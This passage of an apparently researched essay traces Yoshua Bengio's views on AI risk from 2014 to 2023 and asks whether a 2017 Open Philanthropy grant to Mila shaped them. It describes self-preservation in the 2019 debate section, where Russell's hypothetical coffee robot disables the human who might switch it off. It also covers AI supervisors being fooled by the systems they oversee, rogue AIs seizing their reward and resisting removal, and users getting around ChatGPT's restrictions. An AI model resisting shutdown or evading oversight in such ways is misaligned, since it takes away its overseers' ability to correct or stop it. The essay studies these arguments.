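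Open Philanthropy also hoped to bring students into the field, and at least one McGill student went on to do safety work. Lowe, who was doing his PhD with Pineau and had co-written the chatbot paper, joined OpenAI and worked with its safety team. It is unclear whether the grant paid him. He had worked on chatbots and on how groups of agents learn to communicate, so OpenAI might well have hired him without the grant.

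The known papers alone make a weak case for the Montreal grant. A sympathetic reading is that this is typical of early funding for a new field, especially from a funder that expected many of its grants to fail.

### Did Open Philanthropy renew the grant?

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have renewed the grant. In late 2025, its public list of grants to Mila had only two entries, the $2.4 million of 2017 and a later award of $237,931. The later award was for research on a different subject, whether AI systems could be conscious and whether their interests could matter morally, in collaboration with the Université de Montréal and the Future of Humanity Institute. It was to pay for students, postdoctoral researchers, publications and workshops. Open Philanthropy noted that the award followed its 2017 support, but did not call it a renewal.

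Under the terms Open Philanthropy had set, the lack of a renewal is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the research or the discussions with Bengio went less well than it had hoped. By 2020 Mila had a lot of government money, so Bengio may not have asked for more. Open Philanthropy had by then also planned to support students directly through fellowships, which would not show up as grants to Mila. The second award suggests the two organisations were still on good terms.

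Notes from the planned yearly conversations with Bengio would be more informative, because they could show how he had used the money and whether he and Open Philanthropy had come to agree. But Open Philanthropy had not promised to publish notes on every conversation, so missing notes would not mean that the conversations were skipped or went badly.

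## What did Bengio think about AI risk before 2023?

Without notes from those conversations, the best evidence of how Bengio's views developed is his public statements. Some were made at the time, in interviews, conference slides, a Facebook debate and an opinion piece. The rest are recollections from 2023 and 2024, after he had become alarmed. The recollections are more detailed, but people who change their minds often simplify what they used to think, so the earlier statements deserve more weight where the two conflict.

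"Taking AI risk seriously" can mean different things. A researcher can think safety research is worth doing without believing that a catastrophe is a real possibility. He can also accept that the danger is real but leave it to a later generation, or take years to change his own work because of it. Bengio thought safety research was worthwhile by 2017 at the latest and accepted by 2019 that loss of control was a real risk, but he did not redirect his own work before 2023.

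### Early remarks, 2014 to 2016

In about 2013, Bengio first came across the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence, as he recalled in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, an interview from autumn 2023. He paid little attention. Like many of his colleagues, he thought the danger was so distant that nobody could do much about it, and that AI would bring many benefits first.

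Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI, which was released on January 11, 2015 (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), as the letter is titled, calls research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely". It mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or loss of control. Eliezer Yudkowsky signed it, and so did Yann LeCun, who has argued for years that fears of an AI takeover are misplaced. Bengio's signature therefore shows little more than that he approved of safety research.

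Later that month Popular Science published *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), an article on what several AI researchers thought of superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, and of Elon Musk's warnings about it. The journalist wrote scornfully of such warnings, but noted that Bengio talked about the present "without slamming the door on the future unknown".

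Bengio gave a fuller answer a year later, in Will Knight's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016), an interview for MIT Technology Review. Knight asked whether AI could start improving itself and become difficult to control. "It's not how AI is built these days," Bengio replied. Machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and improved only in very specialised ways. He used to think that the field should be called "artificial stupidity". When Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI, Bengio said "Absolutely", but he was more worried about misuse than about computers taking over. He mentioned military uses and manipulative advertising, and he also worried that many people would lose their jobs. (The subtitle, which accuses worried people of "misunderstanding the state of computer science", is the magazine's and not a quotation from him.)

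These answers were about the AI of 2016. In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a LessWrong discussion of the interview, one reader complained that Bengio had addressed imminent dangers but not those that might come later. Another commenter, who said he was a PhD student in Bengio's lab, wrote that he had talked to Bengio about the subject several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue". If the student was right, Bengio's views were already changing before the conference usually credited with changing them.

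### The Asilomar conference

That conference took place at Asilomar in California in January 2017, about six months before the date Open Philanthropy gives for its grant. The Future of Life Institute, which organised it, put Bengio, LeCun and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind on a panel about creating human-level AI.

Under the heading "Still Far Away" in his 2017 slides, *Creating Human-Level AI*, Bengio noted that all of AI's industrial successes relied on supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers for the training examples. The resulting networks picked up on superficial clues, which made them easy to fool. For example, a network might decide that a photograph contained an animal because there was greenery in the background. He listed missing abilities, including discovering causes and "actually understanding language", but gave no dates.

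One slide was about safety. Bengio wrote that people could build an AI that understood the world without having much influence in it, but that in practice they would want AI that acts. Such systems, he wrote, would need to incorporate human values. He thought they would have to learn those values somehow, because people disagree about ethics. He suggested inverse reinforcement learning, which the McGill researchers worked on in *OptionGAN* later that year.

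After the conference, Bengio agreed with his interviewer, Ariel Conn, that he hadn't been thinking about AI safety quite as much beforehand (*Yoshua Bengio Interview*, 2017). The discussions of safe AI had left a strong impression on him, and he found the technical proposals of Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell "pretty inspiring". But he thought the speakers had said too little about people misusing AI. He considered irresponsible or malicious use one of the greatest dangers, and thought a more equal society would reduce it.

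Bengio also signed the 23 Asilomar Principles, which came out of the conference. One is that highly autonomous systems should be designed so that their goals "can be assured to align with human values". Bengio agreed with all of it except the word "assured". He said in 2017 that some human values are innate and that machine learning and philosophy might not be able to capture them completely, so he would have preferred something like "we'll do our best". In 2023, however, he treated the lack of any such assurance as a reason for alarm.

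His interview with Conn also helps in interpreting a comment in *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a 2017 LessWrong discussion. The commenter welcomed the news as "a pretty large change of mind" for Bengio, having found him "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" when they talked at a conference three years earlier. That year's Future of Life Institute conference "seems to have changed his mind", the commenter wrote.

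This is one person's memory of one conversation, and nobody else has confirmed it. The first half is plausible, since it fits Bengio's own recollection that he paid little attention to the subject at the time. The second half is a guess, as the word "seems" indicates, and probably gives the conference too much credit. The commenter apparently had only 2014 and 2017 to compare. Between those years, Bengio signed the open letter and, according to the student in his lab, shifted his views. Another commenter in the same discussion credited Bengio's student David Krueger instead.

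Bengio also told Conn that the conference had been useful "in the context of doing this grant", because it helped him understand a community he hadn't really known before. He didn't name the grant, but it was most likely Open Philanthropy's. If so, he was already planning safety research in January 2017, and Asilomar strengthened an existing interest. The money hadn't arrived yet, so it can't have shaped his views at that point, but preparing the application may have given him a reason to listen.

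By the time of the award, Bengio thought safety research was worthwhile. He also believed that AI could do serious harm, but mainly through the people using it. The "significant overlap" that Open Philanthropy saw between his views and its own was probably more about the value of the research than about how near or large the danger was. He showed no sign of doubting his main line of work, though he told Conn that he would be "much more comfortable" with it if he also talked to politicians and the media about its effects.

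### Public work in the first years of the grant

In a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled starting a discussion with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities about ethical and legal limits on AI. The discussion led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018. From 2020 to 2022 he led the working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that advises governments. He described this work as part of his thinking about AI's effects on society, which he mostly expected to be good. He was also working on uses of AI in drug discovery and against climate change, and on biases that can lead to discrimination.

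His interviews from these years also centre on what people might do with AI. For *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford (2018) interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs between February and August 2018 and let them revise the transcripts before publication. Ford opened the chapter on Bengio with his remark that neither current AI nor any he could foresee "in the reasonable future" would have a moral sense. This fits with Bengio's opposition to autonomous weapons; he had signed an open letter against them. Later in 2018, MIT Technology Review asked him about the idea of an AI race between countries, and he said, "I don't like it" (quoted in Slashdot's *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI, is Worried About Its Future*).

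Ford also asked everyone for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Only Ray Kurzweil (2029) and Rodney Brooks (2200) let him publish their guesses under their own names. Bengio either guessed anonymously or did not guess.

Bengio stayed in touch with the people he had met at Asilomar. In early 2019 he discussed possible paths to human-level AI with Nick Bostrom and others at the Future of Life Institute's next conference, in Puerto Rico, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Possible Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy had hoped he would become an active member of the AI safety community, and to some extent he did. But he had gone to Asilomar before the grant, so he might well have gone to Puerto Rico without it.

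### Reading *Human Compatible*

In 2019 Bengio evaluated a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Russell's book about how people could lose control of AI. Russell argued that giving a very capable machine a fixed goal is dangerous because the goal will almost certainly leave out something people care about. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore act cautiously.

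Bengio endorsed the book at the time. His endorsement appears among the advance praise in CHAI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), an announcement by Russell's research centre at Berkeley. He described the problem of machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend" as "a fundamental challenge for humanity". Authors collect endorsements to sell books, so this one is only weak evidence of his views, but he could have praised the writing without calling the problem fundamental.

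In his 2023 essay, Bengio wrote that the book had made him more aware that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence if people failed to keep control of it. He understood the argument "intellectually" but had not taken in emotionally what it meant for him and his career. He still believed that AI research was on a good course for science and society, though it would need some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought the threat to humanity's existence deserved attention but would become relevant only in the distant future.

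Bengio also set out the reasons he had found convincing at the time:

- Human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away".
- The systems in his lab were so incompetent compared with people that it was hard to feel threatened by them.
- Society would get large benefits from AI well before it became dangerous.
- Human-level AI would probably work quite differently from current methods, so it was hard to design safety measures for it in advance.

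Bengio was glad that some people studied AI safety, and was "quite content" to carry on with his own research. He never considered that some knowledge might be dangerous, or that researchers should perhaps keep some code private.

Bengio wrote this account after he changed his mind, and he may have exaggerated his earlier blindness a little, since that story made sense to him and made his warning more striking. In the Obsolete interview, he said that ten or even five years earlier he might have answered worries about smarter-than-human AI with "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want", and that he began to realize this was not so easy when he read Russell's book. But he had told Conn in January 2017 that perfect alignment might be impossible, so he seems to have known more before he read the book than he later remembered. The rest of his account matches what he said at the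 time quite well.

### The debate with LeCun, Russell and Zador

The best evidence from the time is a long argument on Facebook in autumn 2019. LeCun had posted "Don't Fear the Terminator", a Scientific American article in which he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Russell and others disagreed in the comments, and by October 10 The Next Web had covered the argument in *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019). A LessWrong user then copied the comments, with light corrections, into *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

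Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off. Russell illustrated it with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of a shutdown is 1%, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 points if it leaves the button alone and 1 point if it presses it. The robot therefore presses the button, without any hatred or survival instinct, and would do so however small the chance of a shutdown was.

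Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they might retaliate. In the example, the robot would leave the person alone if pressing the button lost it more than 0.01 points on average. LeCun thought designers could easily build in safeguards, would have to be "unbelievably stupid" not to, and could correct the objective if a problem appeared anyway. Russell replied that companies were already giving powerful systems the wrong objectives, such as Facebook's former goal of maximising clicks, which LeCun had just mentioned. Both sides could accept the arithmetic of the coffee robot, but they disagreed about whether designers would foresee enough of the ways a system could go wrong, or have time to fix the ones they missed.

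Bengio acted partly as a moderator, asking LeCun to respond to Russell and then summarising both positions. He thought the argument came down to whether people could handle misaligned values. He wrote that it was "not clear we can for sure", though it seemed reasonable to think that people would be able to in the future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not willing to take that risk with humanity's existence.

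On the technical points he often leaned towards Russell. LeCun suggested that if people could build AI clever enough to evade its objectives, they could build equally clever AI to set those objectives, much like the judging network in the method that Bengio and Goodfellow had introduced in 2014. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stops learning, the network that produces content ends up repeating whatever the judge rates most highly. An AI that supervises another AI could presumably have the same weakness, and the second system would learn to do what the supervisor wrongly rates highly. Bengio said he liked Russell's alternative, in which an AI that is unsure of the consequences avoids actions that might hurt people.

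He expressed the most concern about AI risk in his last comment, which is close to what he said in 2023. He wrote that as companies, governments and perhaps AI systems became more powerful, they could more easily exploit gaps between their objectives and the common good. The damage would also be greater, "potentially threatening the whole of society", and there would be little time or warning to react.

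But he did not think it was urgent. He said such machines were "not for tomorrow", and he agreed with LeCun that the real issues were quite different from the Terminator scenarios in the media. He called for more research on how machines could learn moral values, and thought it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues". He again raised misuse, which he considered a serious concern even without superintelligent AI. By October 2019, Bengio accepted that loss of control was a real risk and could explain why the usual reassurances were weak.

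### Where he stood in 2022

On February 1, 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bengio published an opinion piece in CTV News, *Could AI one day be smarter than the human brain?* He was confident that people could build AI smarter than themselves, but thought it far from certain that it could be wildly smarter, because many computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow. He saw "no scientific basis" for predicting when any of this would happen, and compared people who named a date for superintelligence to Nostradamus.

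He sensibly concluded from this uncertainty that governments should start regulating AI right away. But the dangers he named were military uses, discrimination, and people who exploit AI out of a desire for power, money or revenge. He did not mention loss of control. The omission is only weak evidence that he had become less worried since 2019, because the article was short and written for the general public, and he did want to "introduce compassion in machines", which is related to alignment. Still, someone who thought loss of control was an urgent problem would probably have found room for it.

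His research had not changed direction either. At the time of the article, he had been trying for years to give deep learning the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call system 2, the lack of which was one of the main obstacles to human-level AI. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, he had been working for over two years on a new way of training large neural networks that might make such reasoning possible.

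The 2017 grant complicates this a little, because Bengio had taken money for safety research and some of his students may have done such research because of it. But he had added this research to his existing programme, and the grant could have paid for only a small part of his group. The 2023 essay describes safety in this period as something that "some people studied", even though he had taken a grant to study it himself. Either he had forgotten the grant or, more likely, safety research had never become central to how he saw his own work.

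All of his reasons for carrying on as before depended on human-level AI being far away. He avoided giving dates at the time, so the estimate of decades to centuries comes only from his later recollections, but it is consistent with his describing human-level AI as "still far away" in 2017 and "not for tomorrow" in 2019. In a 2024 interview with ACM ByteCast, he recalled also thinking that AI would take at least ten years, and possibly several decades, to master language, which he had listed at Asilomar among its missing abilities.

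## What changed Bengio's mind in 2023?

Bengio says he changed his mind because ChatGPT and GPT-4 convinced him that human-level AI could be only years away. He already accepted that nobody knew how to guarantee control of such a system, so a problem he had considered distant became urgent.

### From looking for failures to a shorter timeline

Bengio gave his most detailed account in the August 2023 essay in which he also described his reaction to *Human Compatible*. He wrote that when ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. He found questions it answered incoherently, which suggested to him that it was still far from system 2 abilities, or deliberate reasoning.

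Within a month or two he was more and more impressed. ChatGPT still made things up and contradicted itself, but it had largely mastered language and could usually produce "the appearance of reasoning". He thought the best systems were now essentially passing the Turing test, in which a person chatting by text tries to tell whether they are talking to a human or a machine.

When GPT-4 followed in March 2023, Bengio saw clear progress on system 2 abilities. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design, used more computing power, and trained the system for longer or on more and better data. He had argued in his papers that deep learning lacked certain ingredients for reasoning, but some of the progress he had expected to require new ideas now seemed to have come from scale.

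In July 2023, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and LeCun still thought some aspects of reasoning were missing, while Hinton believed the necessary ingredients were probably known. Bengio had not concluded that scale alone would supply the missing pieces, but his own research, presumably on the new training method he had been working on for over two years, led him to think that the field "could be close to a breakthrough" on them.

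So his new timeline depended partly on his confidence in his own research, which few other people could judge. Scientists are often too hopeful about their own ideas, but he had little to gain from this conclusion, which made him doubt the value of his life's work.

By August he expected human-level AI in "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence", instead of decades to centuries. He described the change with slightly different numbers in his June *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, his written testimony, his spoken testimony (recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript: Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*, 2023), and the autumn interview with Obsolete.

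| Statement in 2023 | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| June, FAQ | 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years (95% confidence, for superhuman AI) |
| July, written testimony | A few decades to a century | A few years to a couple of decades |
| July, spoken testimony | Decades or even centuries | A few years or decades |
| August, essay | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years (90% confidence) |
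| Autumn, interview | 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years |

In the interview, the journalist Garrison Lovely brought up the range of 20 to 100 years, and Bengio answered, "Yeah, exactly." Lovely was repeating what Bengio had written in June.

Bengio's new estimate is fairly stable, but the figures for his earlier view are all recollections and range from a century to "centuries", so the apparent size of the change depends on which earlier figure is used. A move from 20–100 years to 5–20 years is large, but the two ranges meet at 20 years, and the old one includes the 45 years that machine learning researchers had given in the 2016 survey. In February 2022 he compared people who named a date for superintelligence to Nostradamus, but about sixteen months later he was giving a range himself.

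### One plus one equals two

Bengio's reasoning in 2023 comes down to five claims:

1. Brains are biological machines, so people can in principle build AI that matches them.
2. This may happen within years.
3. A computer that learns as well as a person will soon surpass people.
4. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system does what people want.
5. Even if somebody found out, other people might build or use dangerous systems anyway.

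He already held the first claim in 2022.

The third was partly new. In 2022 he had doubted that AI could become wildly smarter than people, since many computing problems get exponentially harder as they grow. By August 2023 he believed that superhuman AI would follow "automatically" from the principles of human-level intelligence, and credited a talk Hinton gave in May. The argument is that computers can copy what they have learned to one another, while people have to explain it. Speech carries about 39 bits per second. At that speed, passing on a trillion 16-bit numbers, roughly what a very large neural network might contain, would take 13,000 years. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take under three minutes. Many copies of a system can therefore learn from different data and pool the results.

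This doesn't really answer his objection from 2022, since faster sharing does not make an exponentially hard problem easy. But an AI doesn't have to be far smarter than people to be dangerous. As Bengio pointed out in the FAQ, a system that mastered language but not robotics could still do great harm by manipulating people or paying them to act for it.

He had largely accepted the fourth claim by 2019, when he debated the subject with LeCun. His reading on AI safety in 2023 made him more certain of it. He came to what he called a "critically important conclusion" that people did not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable, but that researchers, including himself until then, were racing to build one.

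The fifth grew out of his oldest worry, misuse. He now also feared that someone would take a method for building safe AI and apply it unsafely, or deliberately create machines with interests of their own. In the interview with Lovely, he said he realised this only after his timeline had changed.

So the second claim is the main new one. Bengio told Lovely that he had known since reading Russell's book that the safety problem was hard, so once his timeline changed, "one plus one equals two". Nobody knew how to make AI safe, and it might arrive in five years.

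A formula in the FAQ shows how much the timeline matters. Bengio asked readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming that regulation does not change:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- C: if so, someone's instructions will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
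- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The approximate risk is then:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that B or C or both happen, assuming they are independent. If B has a 10% chance, C 20% and D 50% (illustrative numbers, not Bengio's), the bracket is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the risk is 14% of P(A). Someone who expects superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years should put both P(A) and the risk over the next decade close to zero. Someone who spreads their expectations evenly over 5 to 20 years should put P(A) at about a third, or somewhat less given the condition about price. That raises the risk to almost 5% without any change in their opinions about misuse, alignment and society's defences.

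One objection in the FAQ is that researchers often think they are close to human-level AI, only to find new obstacles. Bengio agreed that this might happen again, but replied that a fair chance of human-level AI being near was enough to justify precautions when the possible harm included extinction. That seems right for research and preparation. It is less clear how far his argument justifies measures with bigger downsides, such as slowing AI down, because the case for those depends more on the actual probabilities.

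### Four months of public warnings

On March 29, 2023, Bengio signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* (2023). His name is first among the prominent signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*.

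His explanation that spring, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, was much more cautious than his later essays. Bengio wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion. But he was mainly worried about people using AI to manipulate public opinion and concentrate power. He thought these dangers were easy to predict, unlike the danger of AI causing harm its programmers didn't intend, though he wanted researchers to study both.

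He also distanced himself from "long-termism", a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future and is influential in effective altruism. On existential and long-term risks, he wrote, "I am not aligned with many of the things that have been written". He did not want concern about these risks to distract from the harm AI was doing to people alive today. Almost six years after the grant, he had not fully adopted the outlook common among the people most worried about AI.

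Over the next two months his emphasis moved to loss of control. On May 7 he published *AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?*, which he has since revised. He proposed building AI that would develop theories about the world without having goals or acting on its own. It would weight many theories by their probability given the data and average their answers. Suppose one theory of how a drug works has a probability of 90% and implies no serious side effects, while another has a probability of 10% and implies a 50% chance of them. Averaging the two gives a risk of 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, which a system would miss if it adopted only the more likely theory.

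The proposal drew on the same kind of research that had made him think reasoning was within reach. But he recognised that a safe design would not be enough, because anyone could write a simple program that queries such a system for ways to achieve a goal and then carries out the answers. That spring, a program called Auto-GPT had already used ChatGPT in this way to act on the internet.

The press was still covering Bengio's more familiar concerns. On May 18, Bove (2023), in *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech's arms race ...*, reported his warning that competition between technology companies threatened the nature of truth. Four days later Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), his first attempt at a formal argument that people could lose control of AI. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humanity.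 He argued that people could build one as soon as they knew the principles of superintelligence, because they could already train systems to pursue goals and did not know how to align them.

Bengio conceded that being able to build such a system does not mean people will, so he described several ways it might happen. A person who wants to kill many people could build one on purpose. A company or an army trying to beat its rivals could build one by accident, by giving a system more autonomy. Or the system could find a way to control its own reward and then resist anyone who tried to take it away, as in Karnofsky's example from 2016. Bengio thought the first route was the easiest to understand, and he was not reassured by how quickly users had gotten around ChatGPT's restrictions.

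Little in the formal argument depends on ChatGPT, so Bengio could have accepted most of it in 2019, when he discussed the coffee robot with Russell and LeCun. This supports his claim that he already knew the arguments and that the timeline made them urgent.

At the end of May he signed a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". He testified to the Senate on July 25 with Russell and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In his written testimony, Bengio said that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years" and that no advanced AI system was demonstrably safe against it. He asked governments to regulate who could use powerful AI and what it could do, to spend far more on safety research, and to prepare defences against rogue AI.

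### How reliable is his account?

The timing is well supported. In February 2022 Bengio published an article on the dangers of AI that did not mention loss of control, and 13 months later he signed the pause letter. Within about five months of ChatGPT's release, he wrote that the unexpected speed of progress had changed his opinion, so he can't have invented this explanation years later.

He has given this explanation consistently since then. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he again attributed his "pivot" to ChatGPT. But one person repeating an account does not confirm it as separate witnesses would, and the repetition may only show that he settled on a story early.

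Bengio's account has also become simpler. In his 2025 TED talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, he placed the change in January 2023, when he was playing with ChatGPT while his grandson Clarence played with old toys. He realised then that AI was moving faster than he had expected and saw how it could go wrong. The scene is plausible, since he had a 20-month-old grandchild in August 2023, who would have been about 13 months old that January. But in his August essay he described no such moment. He wrote that his concern "gradually grew during the winter and spring" and that GPT-4 played an important part. His spring statement also suggests that he was still more worried about misuse than about loss of control several months after January.

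Time reported in 2023 that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with his account of first looking for its failures. He could have had both responses in different weeks, and the word may reflect how the magazine condensed a long conversation. Where the accounts differ, the 2023 account of a slower change is more trustworthy because it is closer to the events and fits what he published at the time.

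His grandson probably mattered too, though not as evidence that AI would arrive soon. Bengio wrote that he thought about the boy a great deal and could not ignore what might happen to him. In 2019 he had understood Russell's argument only intellectually. Now he had a grandson who would be a young adult at the end of his new timeline, which gave him a reason to take the argument personally. He also described how painful it is for researchers to accept that their work may be destructive, and how easily they find reassuring arguments instead.

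Bengio has disputed a well-known report that he felt "lost" over his life's work. The BBC ran that claim in a headline on May 31, 2023, and the same day *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023) repeated the BBC's quotation, "You could say I feel lost." In August, Bengio denied ever having said this, to the BBC or anyone else. He said he had told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking", for people who had built their careers and identities around the idea that their work was useful. The BBC may have misquoted him, or he may have forgotten the remark. Either way, the correction affects the report's tone more than its substance, since he confirmed that he was questioning whether his research was good for humanity.

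A bigger limitation is that people are usually better at naming the event that set off a change of mind than the conditions that made them ready for it. LeCun had seen the same progress and, according to Bengio's testimony, had also come to think that human-level AI was plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. But Pringle reported that LeCun opposed the pause and was far less worried. If Bengio described LeCun's view correctly, a shorter timeline was not enough to alarm a leading researcher. It alarmed Bengio because he also believed that the safety problem was real and unsolved, which he had come to believe while he had Open Philanthropy's money.

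### No mention of the grant

Bengio does not mention the 2017 grant in his spring statement, the two May essays, the FAQ, the August essay or the interview with Lovely, though he had several natural opportunities to do so. His written testimony listed his earlier efforts to address AI's downsides, including the Montreal Declaration, the Global Partnership on AI and a Canadian government advisory council, but not the $1.6 million he and his Montreal colleagues had received for safety research. In the FAQ he wrote that he had been interested in catastrophic risk "for about a decade". A grant for research on the subject would have been good evidence of that interest, especially as he told Lovely a few months later that he hadn't really paid much attention to the risk.

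His silence is some evidence that the grant was not important to him. He readily named other influences, including Russell's book and his former student David Krueger, so he would probably have mentioned the discussions with Open Philanthropy if they had changed how he thought about AI.

It is not strong evidence, though. Researchers seldom mention funders when they explain their opinions, and Bengio had many larger ones. He may also have preferred not to mention money from a foundation associated with effective altruism while he was distancing himself from long-termism, although nothing he wrote indicates this. Above all, he might not have noticed the grant's influence. If it paid a student who later persuaded him of something, he would remember the student rather than the funder.

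The last chapter of 80,000 Hours' interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), recorded on April 16, 2026, is about why he changed his mind, so it may mention the grant.

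## By what routes could the grant have influenced him?

The grant could have influenced Bengio without his noticing. It might have done so through the research he did with the money, contact with Open Philanthropy and its advisers, or people in his lab. It might also have made AI safety a normal subject at Mila, so that he already had arguments and colleagues to draw on when ChatGPT was released.

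### The research itself

The research could have changed Bengio's mind only if he worked on a safety problem under the grant, or closely supervised someone who did, and found it harder than he expected. He would also have had to conclude that far more capable systems would have the same problem. This is plausible in general, because a researcher who spends a year failing to teach an agent what people want will probably be less confident that engineers can simply build AI to do as it is told.

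There is no sign that Bengio came to worry about AI risk through his own research. He did not co-write any of the papers that name Open Philanthropy. In August 2023, he looked back over a decade of his work and did not mention any safety research. He also traced his conclusion that nobody knows how to control an AI agent to reading he did that year, which suggests he had not spent years running into the problem in his own lab.

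The research that did help change his mind was his work on a new training method to make AI more capable. He must have begun that work by early 2021, near the end of the grant, but nothing connects the two.

The main gap in the evidence is how Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal spent their $1.6 million. A list of the projects it paid for might still show that he supervised safety work that went badly. But when he explained at length in 2023 why he thought the problem was unsolved, he named Russell's book rather than any such experience, which he would probably have remembered.

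### Contact with Open Philanthropy

Contact with Open Philanthropy could have influenced Bengio if someone there, or one of its advisers, had persuaded him before the winter of 2022–23 that human-level AI might be near or that controlling it was an unsolved problem. There is no public account of what the two sides discussed in their planned conversations.

The best evidence that Open Philanthropy and Mila stayed in touch is a later grant of C$295,900 for research on AI consciousness. Open Philanthropy's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* dates the award to November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the funder and the institute were in contact before Bengio's 2023 shift. If the 2017 grant ran for its full four years, the new award came about four months after it ended.

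The award is much weaker evidence about Bengio himself. Open Philanthropy did not name him, or anyone else at Mila, as a leader of the project. The research was also on AI consciousness, which concerns how people might harm AI rather than the risks to people that alarmed Bengio in 2023.

Still, the project probably brought people at Mila together with others who had thought about loss of control for years. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, had once run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The project's Oxford partner was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom led. The Université de Montréal received a companion grant for postdoctoral researchers and students on the same project, according to Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. If any of this influenced Bengio, it did not show quickly.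 His CTV News article on the dangers of AI, published three months after the award to Mila, left out loss of control.

Open Philanthropy also recommended $50,000 to Mila for a workshop on human-level AI that would bring together experts on AI and on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the funder's technical advisers in 2016, was to lead the workshop. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to Mila includes the other two awards but not this one, perhaps because the funder recorded it under the institute's newer name.

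A workshop on that subject could easily have affected someone's timeline, so its date matters. Open Philanthropy called Steinhardt a professor, which he was not yet in 2017, so the workshop came after the original grant. But it is unclear whether this was before or after ChatGPT's release. If the workshop came before, it would be the most relevant contact on record, but if it came after, Bengio's new views may have been the reason for holding it.

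Even if all the planned conversations took place, there were only three or four over the life of the grant. A student in Bengio's lab had argued with him about AI risk far more than that in a single email thread two years before the money arrived.

### David Krueger

That student was David Krueger. In late 2012 he watched an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, in which a neural network produced text one character at a time. The text was mostly incoherent, but the network made up plausible new words. In his memoir, *Diary of a doomer*, Krueger recalls that until then he had thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and that afterwards he thought it might be only a couple of decades away. He already feared that AI would eventually replace people.

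Krueger moved to Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree, with Bengio as one of his supervisors. He later told Canada's parliament that he had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry about extinction. He found that "nobody was really thinking about it". At first he kept fairly quiet. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, he answered that it would "eat the earth", and the others looked at him as if he were crazy.

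The argument with Bengio began after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book argued that AI would become vastly more intelligent than people and then probably wipe them out, and the press coverage annoyed many AI researchers. Krueger recalls Bengio saying that people "read too much science fiction". Bengio went on Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster, to play down the worries. He then sent the lab's mailing list the interview and an article criticizing the Future of Life Institute's open letter, probably in early 2015, since the letter came out that January. Bengio had signed the letter himself, so his sending the article is another reason not to read much into his signature.

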